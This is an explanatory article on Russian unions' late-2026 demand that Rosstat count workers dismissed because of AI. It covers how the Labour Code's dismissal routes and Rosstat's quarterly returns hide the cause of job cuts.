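# The Russian union call for Rosstat to count workers dismissed because of AI

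## What the union leader asked for, and who was involved

In November 2026 Sergei Vostretsov, chairman of the Russian trade union association SOTSPROF, called for an official count of workers dismissed because of artificial intelligence. He asked deputies of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, to require Rosstat, the Federal State Statistics Service, to keep separate figures on these dismissals. He said employers now disguise such cuts as ordinary procedures.

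Rosstat compiles the country's labour figures from employers' returns, so a count of workers dismissed because of AI would have to start with what employers record. A contract can end in several ways. In a staff reduction, the employer abolishes posts or cuts headcount, and owes the worker notice and severance pay set by law. In an agreement of the parties, the two sides end the contract on terms they negotiate. A worker may also resign, willingly or under pressure. The Labour Code, the federal law that lists the permitted grounds for ending a contract, has no separate ground for AI, so a company that no longer needs its clerks because a language model handles customer correspondence will use one of the existing procedures.

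"Disguise" is therefore a stronger word than the argument needs. Some employers may well hide their reasons, but an employer who abolishes ten posts because of AI and records a staff reduction has not lied, since the posts are gone. Inspectors could deal with the problem if it were mostly dishonesty. But if the form has nowhere to record AI as the cause, it will miss cuts by honest employers too.

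The demand also depends on how AI-caused dismissals are defined. The most natural definition is a dismissal that would not have happened, or not at that time, if the employer had not adopted AI. This can be hard to apply. If a firm installs a chatbot in spring, loses a large client in summer and dismisses half its support staff in autumn, it is unclear how many of those dismissals belong in the count. The employer is best placed to judge but may not want to say. Because Vostretsov asked about dismissed workers, his count would also leave out attrition, where a firm shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

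### The two union organisations

Vostretsov was addressing the State Duma, where he had served from 2016 to 2021 as a member of United Russia, the governing party. He chairs SOTSPROF, a union association that activists founded in 1989 as an alternative to the official Soviet unions. The successor to those official unions, the Federation of Independent Trade Unions of Russia (FNPR), is the country's largest union federation. SOTSPROF is much smaller, and deputies could easily ignore a demand from its chairman alone.

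Nina Kuzmina, deputy head of the FNPR, made nearly the same request at a Duma round table on 30 November. The FNPR descends from the Soviet trade union system, and the organisation behind the first request was founded in opposition to it, yet both had the same complaint about the statistics. This shared complaint makes the request harder to dismiss as one man's publicity. It is not evidence of how many people AI has displaced, because unions have an interest in a figure they can use in negotiations, whatever its size.

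### Was Vostretsov changing his mind?

In a Telegram post of June 2026, five months before the demand, Vostretsov called the adoption of AI "not a threat" but a powerful driver of the Russian economy that would raise productivity and living standards. The post appears in *Сергей Вострецов* (2026), published by Псковская Лента Новостей, a news site in the north-western city of Pskov that regularly carries his statements.

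Vostretsov was responding to a forecast by the labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, that more intensive adoption of AI would create a need for about 250,000 additional specialists to train models and build them into production. Vostretsov called this a huge chance for students, young people and workers in mid-career. As conditions, he said that the state and business should pay for mass retraining as well as for the technology, and that workers in traditional occupations should have social protection while they adapt. He also proposed a stronger role for unions in monitoring the labour market, drafting industry standards and checking that employers respect labour rights.

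The June post and the November demand are consistent. A technology can raise national output while eliminating some people's jobs, so someone can welcome the growth and still want the job losses counted. The request for union monitoring also fits the demand, since monitoring requires data, which a Rosstat series on AI-caused dismissals could provide.

But the emphasis shifted between June and November. The only number in the June post was the number of jobs that Kotyakov, the minister, said would be gained if adoption sped up. The November demand concerns jobs lost, for which Vostretsov had no official number. "Not a threat" was also, at least in part, a factual claim, and he made it without the figures he later said were missing. If employers really are concealing AI-caused dismissals, neither he nor anyone else could have known in June how large the threat was.

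His other statements that November also welcomed technology on certain conditions. On 9 November he argued that Russia should raise productivity through new equipment, modern technology and training, not by giving employees more work, and that real incomes should rise alongside productivity. He said that productivity growth without better pay and conditions would just squeeze the last juice out of people (Псковская Лента Новостей, *Профсоюзы СОЦПРОФ выступили за рост зарплат вместе с производительностью труда*, 2026).

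On the 22nd Vostretsov commented on a Labour Ministry standard, in force since March 2025, that sets common rules for how public employment centres inform citizens and employers about the regional job market, workers' rights and modern forms of employment. Псковская Лента Новостей published his comment in *Сергей Вострецов*, under a headline calling a transparent labour market one of the keys to stability. Employment centres can only pass on information that somebody has recorded, so they cannot tell an accountant how many local accountants AI has displaced, because no such figure exists.

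### The round table of 30 November

The Duma had begun to take up the subject by then. At a press conference held by the news agency TASS on 12 November, Eleonora Kavshar, who chairs the Duma's Committee on Labour, Social Policy and Veterans' Affairs, announced a round table on AI and the labour market, according to *В Госдуме обсудят влияние искусственного интеллекта на рынок труда* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

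Six days later she told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Russians should not expect mass job cuts from the introduction of AI. *Депутат Кавшар* (2026), published by Парламентская газета, is based on that interview. She may be right, but her forecast is hard to check because no official series would show it failing. If AI-caused dismissals doubled next year and employers recorded them all as staff reductions or agreements of the parties, readers of the published figures could not distinguish the increase from an ordinary bad year.

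At the round table, Kavshar presented AI mainly as a remedy for Russia's shortage of workers and poor demographic position. She said the discussion was moving from fear of AI to using it to raise productivity. She also noted that the AI law Russia adopted in 2026 does not cover employment relations, and stressed that the Labour Code does not make the adoption of AI a ground for dismissal. The fullest account of the meeting is Парламентская газета's *Увольнять с работы из-за внедрения ИИ предложили запретить* (2026).

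Kuzmina told the meeting that such dismissals do happen, but that the documents leave out the main reason and cite staff reduction, agreement of the parties or the employee's own wish instead. On her account, the absence of AI as a ground for dismissal does not stop employers from cutting jobs because of it, and only means that the documents will not mention it.

Kuzmina then said that without official statistics on how many people lose work because of AI, "we cannot plan" training, retraining or adaptation, and that the statistics should therefore record this new motive for dismissal. Planning would require different data from Vostretsov's complaint about concealment, which Rosstat could address only if it had some way of checking employers' stated reasons. A ministry that wants to place retraining courses needs to know which occupations are shrinking, in which regions and among workers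 of what age. A single national total, even an accurate one, would therefore be of little use to Kuzmina. Rough figures for each group would be enough, as long as the errors did not fall mainly on one trade or one part of the country.

Coverage of the meeting also shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Lenta.ru, relaying the Interfax news agency, headlined its report *Российские профсоюзы не увидели в ИИ угрозы рабочим местам* ("Russian unions saw no threat to jobs in AI", 2026). The headline was based on Kuzmina's estimate that AI could fully replace about 1% of jobs in Russia and partially automate the work of about 30% of employees. At the same event, she also said that people were already losing work because of AI and that the state should count them. Her two statements are compatible, because 1% of jobs in Russia is still a very large number of people. Her estimate also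 concerns jobs that AI could replace, which may differ from the number employers have already cut.

Nearly every figure in the Russian debate that autumn was an estimate or projection, not a count of workers whom employers had dismissed. Deputy labour minister Dmitry Platygin said that about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations where generative AI could change how people do some of their tasks, and that the most affected occupations account for about 3.3% of world employment. Both figures are global estimates of exposure, meaning how much of a job's work AI could do. Kotyakov's 250,000 is a projection of demand for specialists.

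*Депутаты заявили об обеспокоенности граждан возможными сокращениями из-за ИИ* (2026), published in the business daily Vedomosti the day after the meeting, reported that deputies said citizens were worried about possible job cuts because of AI. This is slightly at odds with Kavshar's forecast of 18 November, though a politician can consistently think a fear is exaggerated and still think it calls for a response. Kavshar singled out older workers, who find it harder than young people to learn new skills, and Dmitry Shatunov, a member of the Duma's committee on digital technology and AI, agreed.

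### What officials offered in return

Kavshar's committee answered in general terms. She spoke of plans to respond to AI's influence on workers, and the Duma intends to monitor AI's effects on the labour market, according to the daily Kommersant's *В Госдуме обсудили защиту трудящихся от искусственного интеллекта* (2026). This intention is compatible with what Vostretsov and Kuzmina want, but it is not an instruction to Rosstat, and deputies could pursue it through hearings and expert reports without changing any statistical form.

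Парламентская газета headlined a more drastic proposal, to ban dismissals over the adoption of AI altogether, and added beneath the headline that digital technology should not be a pretext for cutting pay. A ban would face the same difficulty as a count, because a court or labour inspector would have to tell AI-caused dismissals from others using the very documents that Kuzmina says leave out the main reason. It would also make the count harder. Employers now have little to lose by admitting that AI lay behind a staff reduction, but under a ban they would be admitting to breaking the law.

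Platygin told the round table that the Labour Ministry is building a tool on Rabota v Rossii ("Work in Russia"), the state's online job platform. The tool would analyse the text of vacancies, rather than count dismissals, to track which tasks and skills employers now want. The ministry would use the results to follow changes in job requirements and update training programmes in time.

He linked this to a reform of professional standards, the documents that set out the requirements for a post and the qualifications and skills its holder needs. He admitted that officials cannot rewrite them fast enough. The ministry has drafted a bill that would split each standard into a stable core of basic knowledge and skills and a flexible part covering the industry, the specialisation and the technology in use. The flexible part would not have the force of a regulation, so the ministry could change it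 quickly. It would also serve as the basis for further training courses.

This partly serves Kuzmina's purpose. If vacancies for a given job increasingly require the ability to check a model's output, a retraining course can teach that, and designing the course does not require knowing how many people AI has displaced. But the tool cannot show how many people need the course, because vacancies describe the workers employers hope to hire, not those they have dismissed. Advertisements for junior bookkeepers might fall because firms have replaced bookkeepers with AI, because firms have stopped expanding, or because nobody is leaving their existing posts. The tool does not help with Vostretsov's purpose of bringing concealed dismissals into view.

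Platygin expected that new technology would only increase demand for human expertise, because somebody has to judge whether an AI system's proposals are correct and safe. On 5 December, Псковская Лента Новостей's *Профсоюзы СОЦПРОФ призвали защитить работников при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* carried a statement by Vostretsov responding to the ministry's estimates. He agreed with the ministry that AI is already changing the nature of work, but objected that the phrase "technical possibility" concerns particular people: accountants, lawyers, office staff and mid-level specialists, who may have less work or need to retrain in a hurry.

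This time he asked for real guarantees of employment, for retraining, and for employers to put their savings from automation into training and new, decently paid jobs. He also wanted employers to warn staff before introducing AI and to assess the consequences for each job with union participation. He said SOTSPROF would seek to have these measures written into law. He did not ask for a Rosstat count.

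The last two requests are also relevant to the count, although he did not present them that way. Rosstat would count dismissals after they happened, using whatever reason the employer chose to record. An assessment made when the employer decides to adopt AI would put the expected effect on each job in writing before the employer has to choose a legal ground for dismissing anyone.

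## How Russian law records a job cut

At the round table on 30 November, Eleonora Kavshar said people increasingly ask deputies whether an employer can dismiss them because of AI. She answered that the Labour Code does not include AI as a ground for dismissal, according to Парламентская газета, citing TASS.

She is right that the Code has no separate ground for dismissal because of AI, but the people asking want to know whether they could lose their jobs. They could, because an employer can replace a clerk with software under the ordinary ground for abolishing posts. The missing ground affects only how the dismissal is recorded.

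When a contract ends, a Russian employer records the reason in the worker's work book, a paper or electronic employment record that follows the worker from job to job. Under Article 84.1 of the Labour Code, the entry must use the Code's own wording and cite the article, part and clause, so an employer cannot write "replaced by a chatbot" even if that is true.

The legislation of 2026 did not change this. The framework AI law that the Duma passed in the summer has no rules on the labour market, as Kommersant notes. *Основные изменения в трудовом законодательстве в 2026 году* (2026), from the legal database КонсультантПлюс, lists the year's labour-law changes as of 11 August. It includes only one change to the employer's grounds for dismissal, which concerns workers who steal or destroy property at work.

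### A missing category and a real disguise

When an employer abolishes posts because of AI, staff reduction is the appropriate legal ground for the dismissals. Vostretsov's word "disguise" fits employers who avoid using that ground.

A firm might install a language model to process invoices and tell its five bookkeepers to write resignation letters, hinting that it will otherwise find fault with their work. It would then record five resignations. Because the posts have gone, the firm should have recorded staff reduction as the ground, but it avoided doing so to save money.

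A new category for AI would do little to record job cuts at this firm. An employer who avoids the staff reduction ground because it requires severance will also avoid any AI ground that requires the same severance.

Agreements of the parties are harder to classify. A bookkeeper who accepts three months' pay to leave has agreed to go, so the record is true, but it does not show that the employer made the offer because it was cutting the post either. Calling this a disguise seems too strong if the worker knew what a staff reduction would have paid, but the word fits better if the employer kept quiet about that.

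### Five ways to end the contract

In a staff reduction under Article 81, the employer first changes the staffing table, the internal list of a firm's posts and their pay. Article 180 then requires it to give each affected worker written notice, which the worker signs for, at least two months ahead. A redundancy memo that a kindergarten in the Siberian town of Yugorsk posted for its staff lists the same steps, along with the employer's duty to inform the union in writing. Article 82 sets the deadline for informing the union at two months before the dismissals begin, or three months if they could amount to a mass dismissal. The employer must also notify the state employment service.

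The employer must then offer the worker every vacancy in the area that the worker is qualified and fit to fill, including lower-paid ones. Under Article 179, it must keep the more productive and better-qualified workers and, among equals, give priority to certain groups. Since 1 September 2026 these groups have included workers whose contracts resumed after military service. Federal Law 108-FZ made this change, according to a notice from the Neya district of Kostroma region.

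Severance under Article 178 is one month's average earnings. If the worker has not found a job after a month, the employer also pays for the second month and, in exceptional cases, for a third if the employment service so decides. Valentina Kormush complained to the Constitutional Court that the first payment depended on how many working days fell in the month after dismissal, so public holidays could reduce it. The court barred employers from paying less than average monthly earnings, according to the ombudsman's office in Lipetsk region.

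A job cut produces an order changing the staffing table, a notice to each worker, letters to the union and the employment service, and a dismissal order. The employer need not explain in any of them why it is cutting the posts. One template for the union letter that was circulating in 2026 has blanks for the employer's name, the date, the number of workers and the posts affected, but not for the reason. The employer also does not have to prove in court that it had an objective reason for the cut. A worker has one month to sue over a dismissal, and can argue that the post never really disappeared, that the employer hid vacancies or that it did not give proper notice. The outcome does not depend on whether the employer cut the post because of a chatbot or a lost contract, so a judge has little reason to ask.

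An agreement of the parties needs almost none of this. Under Article 78, the employer and the worker can agree to end the contract at any time, and either may propose it. The Code sets no notice period or minimum payment. The agreement is usually a single page stating the leaving date and the payment, and a dismissal order follows. A worker who regrets signing can cancel the agreement only with the employer's consent or by persuading a court that the worker did not genuinely consent to it.

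Resignation under Article 80 must come from the worker, who gives two weeks' written notice and receives wages and pay for unused leave but no severance. The worker may withdraw the letter during those two weeks unless the employer has already invited, in writing, a replacement it cannot legally refuse. An employer that is abolishing the post will not have invited a replacement, so a support agent who resigned under pressure can normally withdraw the letter. This is no longer possible if the letter asks to leave the same day and the employer accepts it at once, since the two sides may agree to skip the notice period. The worker then has to sue. Under guidance that the Supreme Court issued in 2004, a worker who alleges pressure must prove it, which is difficult when the pressure was a conversation in a manager's office.

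Fixed-term contracts end when their term expires. The employer must in most cases give three calendar days' written warning under Article 79, and owes no severance. Workers can challenge this mainly by arguing that the job was permanent and the employer had no lawful basis for a fixed term. That argument is now weaker against many small firms. КонсультантПлюс reports that since 1 September 2026 small businesses with up to 70 staff may conclude fixed-term contracts by simple agreement with the worker, up from a general limit of 35. Kavshar told the round table that many small and medium-sized employers are counting on neural networks to cut their staffing tables and raise profits. If she is right, some of the firms most eager to replace people with AI can now hire on fixed-term contracts and let them expire, without dismissing anyone.

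The remaining route, Article 74, comes closest to AI in its wording. It lets an employer change the terms of a contract without the worker's consent if organisational or technological conditions have changed, such as through changes in equipment and production technology. An employer could cut a purchasing clerk from five days to three because software now places the routine orders, but could not turn the clerk into a supervisor of the software, since Article 74 does not allow changes to the worker's function, meaning the kind of work the contract describes.

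The employer must give two months' written notice of the new terms and the reasons that made them necessary. Of the five routes, only this one would require a truthful employer to write down that AI was the cause. If the worker refuses the terms, and there is no other suitable job or the worker refuses that too, the contract ends under clause 7 of Article 77, with two weeks' earnings as severance. In a lawsuit, the employer must prove that the change in conditions was real and led to the new terms.

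That makes Article 74 notices attractive to anyone looking for mentions of AI in existing paperwork, but the reasons given in them may not be reliable. An employer that wants to cut pay has to cite a technological or organisational change, and a new AI system is easy to cite. Some firms could therefore blame AI for cuts that have other causes, a practice known as AI washing. The work book would not show whether AI was the real cause, since its entry records only a refusal to work under changed terms, and the wording is the same when the change is a new shift pattern.

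If the changes could lead to mass dismissals, the employer may put staff on part-time work for up to six months, taking the union's opinion into account. A worker who refuses is dismissed under the staff-reduction ground, with its full severance. Two workers who refuse the same shorter week, introduced because of the same software, could therefore be recorded under different grounds.

### What each route costs the employer

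Suppose a support agent earns 100,000 roubles a month, and the firm has just decided that it no longer needs the post. The table adds the wages the firm must pay during the minimum notice period to the severance the Code requires. It leaves out payroll contributions, as well as the pay for unused leave that the employer owes however the job ends.

| Route | Minimum notice | Severance under the Code | Cost in roubles |
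|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reduction | Two months | One month's earnings; a second month, and exceptionally a third, if the worker stays jobless | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| Refusal of changed terms | Two months | Two weeks' earnings | About 250,000 |
| Agreement of the parties | None | None | Whatever the two sides settle on |
| Resignation | Two weeks, given by the worker | None | About 50,000 |
| Expiry of a fixed term | Three calendar days | None | Nothing beyond wages to the end of the term |

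The figures for the first two routes overstate the loss if the agent still does useful work during the notice period. But a firm whose chatbot is already answering customers may get little from the agent in those two months, and it cannot save the money by sending the agent home early. It can dismiss the agent sooner with the agent's written consent, but it must then pay compensation for the rest of the notice period.

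Agreements are popular because both sides can gain from them without anyone behaving badly. An agent who expects to find work within a month can count on about 300,000 roubles from a staff reduction, two thirds of it pay for two more months of work. An offer of 200,000 to leave this week may well be better for that agent, who can start the next job at once and keep the money. The firm saves at least 100,000 and does not have to search for vacancies, rank staff or write to the union. Not every agreement should therefore be treated as a concealed dismissal.

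A signed agreement also protects the firm from lawsuits, because it gives the worker far fewer grounds to challenge the dismissal. Staff reduction has many steps, and a mistake in any of them may be enough for the firm to lose in court. A court that finds a dismissal unlawful can reinstate the worker and order the firm to pay average earnings for the whole period of forced absence, so a six-month case could cost another 600,000 roubles.

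When an employer presses a worker into resigning, it saves money the worker would have received in a staff reduction. The agent in the example loses between 100,000 and 300,000 roubles of severance and about six weeks of wages. *Трудовые права для всех* ("Labour rights for all", 2010), a guide for workers by Gerasimova and Krylova from the Centre for Social and Labour Rights, lists on its title page both how to resign correctly and what to do if an employer is forcing you out. AI may give employers a new reason to press people into resigning, but the method and the incentive existed more than a decade before chatbots could do office work.

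### Cases in which AI came up

Workers who sue can reveal what the forms omit, and at least one Russian worker reportedly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the case in its monitor of AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Worker Replaced by AI* (2025), a Moscow textile company gave a purchasing manager's duties to an AI system and offered her shorter hours at lower pay. She refused, and the company dismissed her. A court found the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to reinstate and compensate her.

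The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. It gives no case number and does not identify the article under which the company dismissed her, so it is weak evidence for any general claim about how Russian courts treat AI. The facts resemble an Article 74 case, because the company introduced new technology, offered her worse terms and dismissed her when she refused them. If the company did use Article 74, the problem was probably that the article covers a worker who keeps the same function on different terms. A manager has no function left to keep if software has taken over all her duties, and staff reduction would have been the natural ground for dismissal, with at least twice the severance. But this is a reconstruction, and the company may have lost for another reason, such as giving notice late.

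AI's role in the case became public only because the manager refused the offer, sued within a month and drew enough attention for journalists to write about it. If she had accepted a payment and signed an agreement, her work book would not have mentioned AI. Her dismissal is one of the few in Russia publicly linked to AI, but it should not remain in a count of jobs lost to AI because she was reinstated.

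Vostretsov's complaint of disguised dismissals is hard to reconcile with a statement from the recruitment service SuperJob. In August, its press office told the city news agency Moskva that it had recorded no dismissals in Russia in which AI was the unstated reason (*Эксперты: На рынке труда в России не фиксируется увольнений из-за внедрения ИИ*, 2026).

SuperJob said employers were reluctant to dismiss staff because they remembered the worker shortage, which peaked in 2024. Instead of replacing people who left, firms automated part of the work and divided the rest among the remaining staff. SuperJob also thought that AI had done more to keep juniors out of some fields, especially IT, than to push experienced people out of their jobs.

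Neither side can show that the other is wrong. A union official hears from members who feel pushed out, while a recruitment service hears mostly from employers and jobseekers, and an employer that had forced a resignation would be unlikely to mention it. SuperJob's account of attrition is more informative because it describes how AI can remove posts without any dismissal, honest or disguised. The attrition it describes also has other causes. Since September 2026, employers have been able to raise the annual overtime limit from 120 to 240 hours per worker through a collective or industry agreement, КонсультантПлюс reports. If four people take on a fifth colleague's work by using a language model and working longer hours, it is hard to say how far AI was responsible for the loss of the fifth post.

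### One hundred support posts

Kavshar gave the call centre as an example of an uncertain case. In the 18 November interview, she acknowledged forecasts that AI would replace operators, but said that customers still try to reach a person and that older people in particular find bots inconvenient. She therefore thought it was too early to tell whether automation would push operators out, according to Kommersant.

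This hypothetical firm installs a chatbot and, over the following year, cuts 100 support posts that it would otherwise have kept. It dismisses 15 people through staff reduction. Another 40 leave by mutual agreement, and 20 resign after managers tell them that the department has no future. Ten are on fixed-term contracts that the firm lets expire but would have renewed without the chatbot. The last 15 leave for their own reasons, such as moving to another city, and the firm does not replace them.

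Only 15 of the 100 lost posts appear as staff reductions. That ground at least has a separate column in Rosstat's figures on departing workers, as its Ivanovo office's release for the fourth quarter of 2025 shows. Such a column would show the 15 redundancies but not the chatbot's role in them.

The true number of AI-caused dismissals is 85, not 100, if one counts the agreements, the non-renewals and all of the resignations. The other 15 people left of their own accord and would have gone anyway. AI removed their posts, which matters to whoever would have applied for them, but it did not end their employment. Staff reductions make up about 18% of the 85.

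Even the figure of 85 depends on a judgement about which resignations to count. Support staff change jobs often, and if eight of the 20 had been planning to leave before their managers spoke to them, the figure drops to 77. The firm may not know which eight, because nobody asks workers about this when they resign.

The firm cuts jobs this way because it costs less. If every agent earns 100,000 roubles a month, putting the 60 who resigned or signed agreements through staff reduction would have cost at least 18 million roubles in notice wages and severance. With agreements at 200,000 each and two weeks' wages for each person who resigned, the firm pays 9 million. Using several routes may also keep it below the threshold for mass dismissal, which industry and regional agreements set. If the threshold were 50 redundancies in a month, 15 would be well below it, while 75 at once would have obliged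 the firm to warn the union three months ahead.

Suppose the Duma had adopted a version of what Vostretsov wants and required employers to mark whether AI caused each staff reduction. An honest firm would report 15. If the requirement covered every way of ending a contract, the same firm could also report the 40 agreements and the 10 non-renewals, for a total of 65. The 20 resignations would probably still be missing, because a manager who has talked someone into resigning is unlikely to admit on a form that the firm wanted to cut the post.

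The firm's staffing table would reflect the full loss more closely than any of the dismissal papers. It would shrink by 100 posts, but only if the firm removed the empty posts instead of keeping them as vacancies. Kavshar's committee had planned to ask businesses at the round table how AI was affecting their staffing tables. However, a staffing table lists posts rather than people, so its total would not distinguish the agent who moved to another city from the one who resigned under pressure.

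## How Rosstat counts dismissals now

Employers add up their hirings and departures and send Rosstat the totals every quarter on form P-4 (NZ), whose title translates as "Information on part-time employment and the movement of workers". Rosstat does not collect dismissal orders or work book entries.

Rosstat's Tyumen office described the procedure in guidance for 2024. Employers file electronically between the 1st and the 8th of the month after the quarter ends, with a separate return for each branch. An employer with nothing to report must still send a blank return. Employers can be penalised for late or false figures, but this does little about disguised dismissals because Rosstat counts departures by the orders employers issue. If a manager talks a clerk into resigning and reports a resignation, the form has been filled in correctly.

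### Four reasons for leaving

In its published results, Rosstat sorts departures into four groups: the worker's own wish, agreement of the parties, staff reduction and other reasons. Expired fixed-term contracts fall under "other reasons", along with departures for military service. Dismissals for refusing changed employment terms probably belong there too.

The firm in the earlier example, which cut 100 support posts after installing a chatbot, would report 15 staff reductions, 40 departures by agreement, 35 resignations and 10 departures for other reasons over the year. The 35 resignations would include 20 people whom managers had pressed to leave and 15 who left for their own reasons.

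Nationally, 2,405,700 people left the organisations covered by Rosstat's figures in the fourth quarter of 2025, and 77.7% of them resigned. Staff reductions made up 1.4%, or 32,600 people. The remaining 502,900 left by agreement or for other reasons, with at least 174,900 in each group. These figures come from the January issue of Rosstat's monthly report on Russia's social and economic situation (Rosstat, 2026).

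If employers had forced one resignation in a hundred, that would be about 18,700 disguised dismissals, more than half the number of staff reductions. Nobody knows the real share, and many of those cases would have nothing to do with AI.

### Who is left out

Small businesses do not file P-4 (NZ), and neither do other organisations with an average of 15 staff or fewer, such as a village museum. Small businesses are also exempt from P-4, the related return on headcount and pay, according to Rosstat's guidance for 2026, *О порядке заполнения и предоставления сведений по форме № П-4*.

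This leaves about half of Russia's employees out of the count. The organisations that Rosstat covers had an average of 33.0 million staff on their payrolls in 2025. Total employment was 74.8 million in June 2026 (Caser, 2026, *Russia Unemployment Rate Edges Up*), so the count misses about 56% of working people. Some of them are self-employed and have no employer to dismiss them. Even if one working person in ten were self-employed, the count would still miss 51% of employees.

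According to Kavshar, small firms hope to use neural networks to cut posts. They could do so without changing any of Rosstat's figures on departures.

Rosstat's count of dismissals also leaves out people on civil-law contracts, who work for an organisation without being its employees. In the organisations that Rosstat covers, they filled an average of 1.6 million jobs in 2025, a third more than in 2024, and 2.0 million in December. In finance and insurance they filled 26% of all jobs. If a bank stopped using 500 of these contractors because AI could do their work, none of them would be counted as dismissed.

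Igor Polyakov, of the Center for Macroeconomic Analysis and Short-Term Forecasting, thought companies might be moving employees onto such contracts before laying them off. His comment appears in *Layoffs Rise in Russia*, by the Free Russia Forum, a Russian opposition organisation. If this is happening, Rosstat would record a departure when the employee changed contract, probably as a resignation or a departure by agreement, and would record nothing when the work stopped.

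### One region's figures

Rosstat's regional offices publish their own results. The Ivanovo office, which covers a region north-east of Moscow, released its figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 on 3 March 2026. Its main table has five columns, each giving the number of people and their share of listed staff, with figures for every sector.

| Column | People | Share of listed staff |
|---|---|---|
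| Hired | 9,500 | 6.1% |
| Of these, hired into newly created jobs | 500 | 0.3% |
| Left | 8,700 | 5.6% |
| Of these, left through staff reduction | 100 | 0.0% |
| Of these, left at their own wish | 7,100 | 4.5% |

A chart adds the agreements and the other reasons. A second table covers people on short hours, idle or on unpaid leave. The release also gives the share of posts that employers were trying to fill.

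None of these columns records why an employer abolished a post, and the table does not even show how many posts employers abolished. It counts separately people hired into new jobs, which Rosstat defines as jobs created through expansion, reorganisation, extra shifts and the like, but has no matching column for people whose jobs disappeared after they left. If five bookkeepers resign, the firm reports five resignations whether it replaces them with software or with five other bookkeepers, though in the second case it also reports five people hired.

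The table also groups workers by their employer's sector, not by occupation, so a factory's accountant appears under manufacturing. The accountants, lawyers and office staff Vostretsov worried about in December are spread across almost every row. Kuzmina could not use the table to decide which of them need retraining.

Regional figures are also small and erratic. In Ivanovo, staff reductions fell by two thirds, from about 210 people in the second quarter of 2025 (1.7% of departures) to about 70 in the fourth (0.8% of a smaller total), while the national figure rose by 38%. The table rounds the 70 to 100. The office also withholds many cells to avoid revealing a single organisation's return, so it could publish even less if it broke the figures down further by cause.

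The Ivanovo office kept the same columns for the first quarter of 2026, when employers hired and lost equal shares of their staff, 5.6%.

National results appear in the January, April, July and October issues of Rosstat's monthly report, each covering the previous quarter. In autumn 2026 a cyberattack made the published data harder to use. Rosstat said it had detected targeted attacks between 29 October and 1 November but found no sign of compromised databases or leaks, according to Vesti.ru, a state news site. The website was working again by 5 November, though Vedomosti reported that some functions were still unavailable. The next day most of the site's Excel files opened an error page, according to The Moscow Times's Russian service, citing the outlet Vyorstka. Rosstat also moved the deadline for 12 reporting forms to 13 November, according to *Хакеры сбили календарь Росстата* (Antipov,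 2026). If the 8 October deadline in the older guidance still applied, third-quarter P-4 (NZ) returns were due before the attacks.

### The rise in staff reductions

Employers reported 107,600 staff reductions in 2025: 21,800 in the first quarter, 23,700 in the second, 29,500 in the third and 32,600 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure was 59% higher than the 20,500 reported a year earlier. Free Russia Forum took the series from calculations by the news site Business-Gazeta, and the fourth-quarter total matches Rosstat's table.

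The table below shows selected sectors in the fourth quarter. The rates use each sector's average number of listed staff in 2025.

| Sector | Staff reductions | Per 10,000 listed staff | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration, defence and social security | 4,900 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Health and social services | 4,600 | 12 | 2.5% |
| Manufacturing | 3,900 | 7 | 1.1% |
| Education | 3,500 | 8 | 1.8% |
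| Transport and storage | 2,900 | 11 | 1.5% |
| Professional, scientific and technical work | 2,400 | 16 | 2.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,100 | 13 | 1.4% |
| Information and communications | 1,000 | 9 | 1.2% |
| Trade | 900 | 3 | 0.2% |
| All sectors | 32,600 | 10 | 1.4% |

Public administration, health and education accounted for 40% of the cuts. Manufacturing ranked third mainly because it employs so many people, and its rate of cuts was below average. The rate in the information and communications sector, which includes software companies, was also slightly below average. That sector cut 1,000 staff in the same quarter and hired 12,500 people into newly created jobs.

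These figures don't show how many reductions AI caused, because employers report cuts in the same column whatever the reason. The table would look no different if AI had caused 5,000 of the fourth-quarter reductions, or 15% of them. The high rate in professional work and the amount of paperwork in government offices could suggest AI, but a ministry also abolishes posts when its budget shrinks, and an engineering consultancy does so when it loses a contract.

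The rise has plausible causes other than AI, most obviously a weaker economy. Rosstat's figures on short hours, which employers supply on the same form, support this explanation. In the fourth quarter, employers had put 97,800 people on part-time work under Article 74, whose scope includes new technology. But 61,500 of them worked for carmakers, where they made up a quarter of all staff. The information and communications sector had about 200 and finance fewer than 50.

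The Moscow Times (2026) also reported a Central Bank figure of 1.6 million people on short hours or idle, up 14.3% over the year, and took it as a sign that firms were cutting costs without mass layoffs. But the figure matches the sum of three of Rosstat's columns, and 1.27 million of those people were working part-time by agreement, including some who had taken a part-time job from the start. The 212,100 idle workers are better evidence of trouble.

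The economy was still growing in late 2025, so a recession cannot explain the fourth-quarter rise. GDP fell by 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Interfax's *Russian GDP falls 0.2% in Q1* (2026), partly because the quarter had three fewer working days than a year earlier. Investment fell by 14.3%, according to Rosstat's April report. Firms that expect worse times often cut staff before their output falls.

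The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Fewer Jobs, Stronger the Competition* (2026) reported that a quarter of Russian employers cut staff in 2025, and that 66% of those cited financial difficulties as the reason. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the Russian economy look weak. Even if the 66% figure is accurate, it does not rule out AI, because a firm short of money may buy software so that it can manage with fewer people.

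Recorded staff reductions could also rise without employers cutting more posts. Employers posted 13% fewer vacancies in December 2025 than a year earlier, Free Russia Forum reports, citing Kommersant. As vacancies become scarcer, a worker who is offered an agreement has more reason to refuse it and hold out for a staff reduction. Rosstat would then record the same cut in a different column.

### Notices to the employment service

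Employers also notify the state employment service before they reduce staff. Rostrud, the Federal Service for Labour and Employment, counts the workers whom employers plan to lay off. The total was 73,572 in June 2025, passed 100,000 in February 2026 and reached 105,147 on 1 April. Rostrud presented the figures on 22 April to the commission in which government, unions and employers negotiate, according to PravdaReport's *Russia Faces Rising Layoffs* (2026), which cites Vedomosti.

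These figures extend into 2026 but are not comparable with Rosstat's. Rostrud counts people facing a planned layoff as of a given date, while Rosstat counts staff reductions completed over three months. A worker with a long notice period may appear in several of Rostrud's monthly totals, but will never appear in Rosstat's if the employer cancels the cut or the worker signs an agreement first. The two measures are easily confused. Politsturm's headline *Число увольнений в России выросло на 43%* (2026) means "The number of dismissals in Russia rose by 43%", but the rise was in planned layoffs between June and April.

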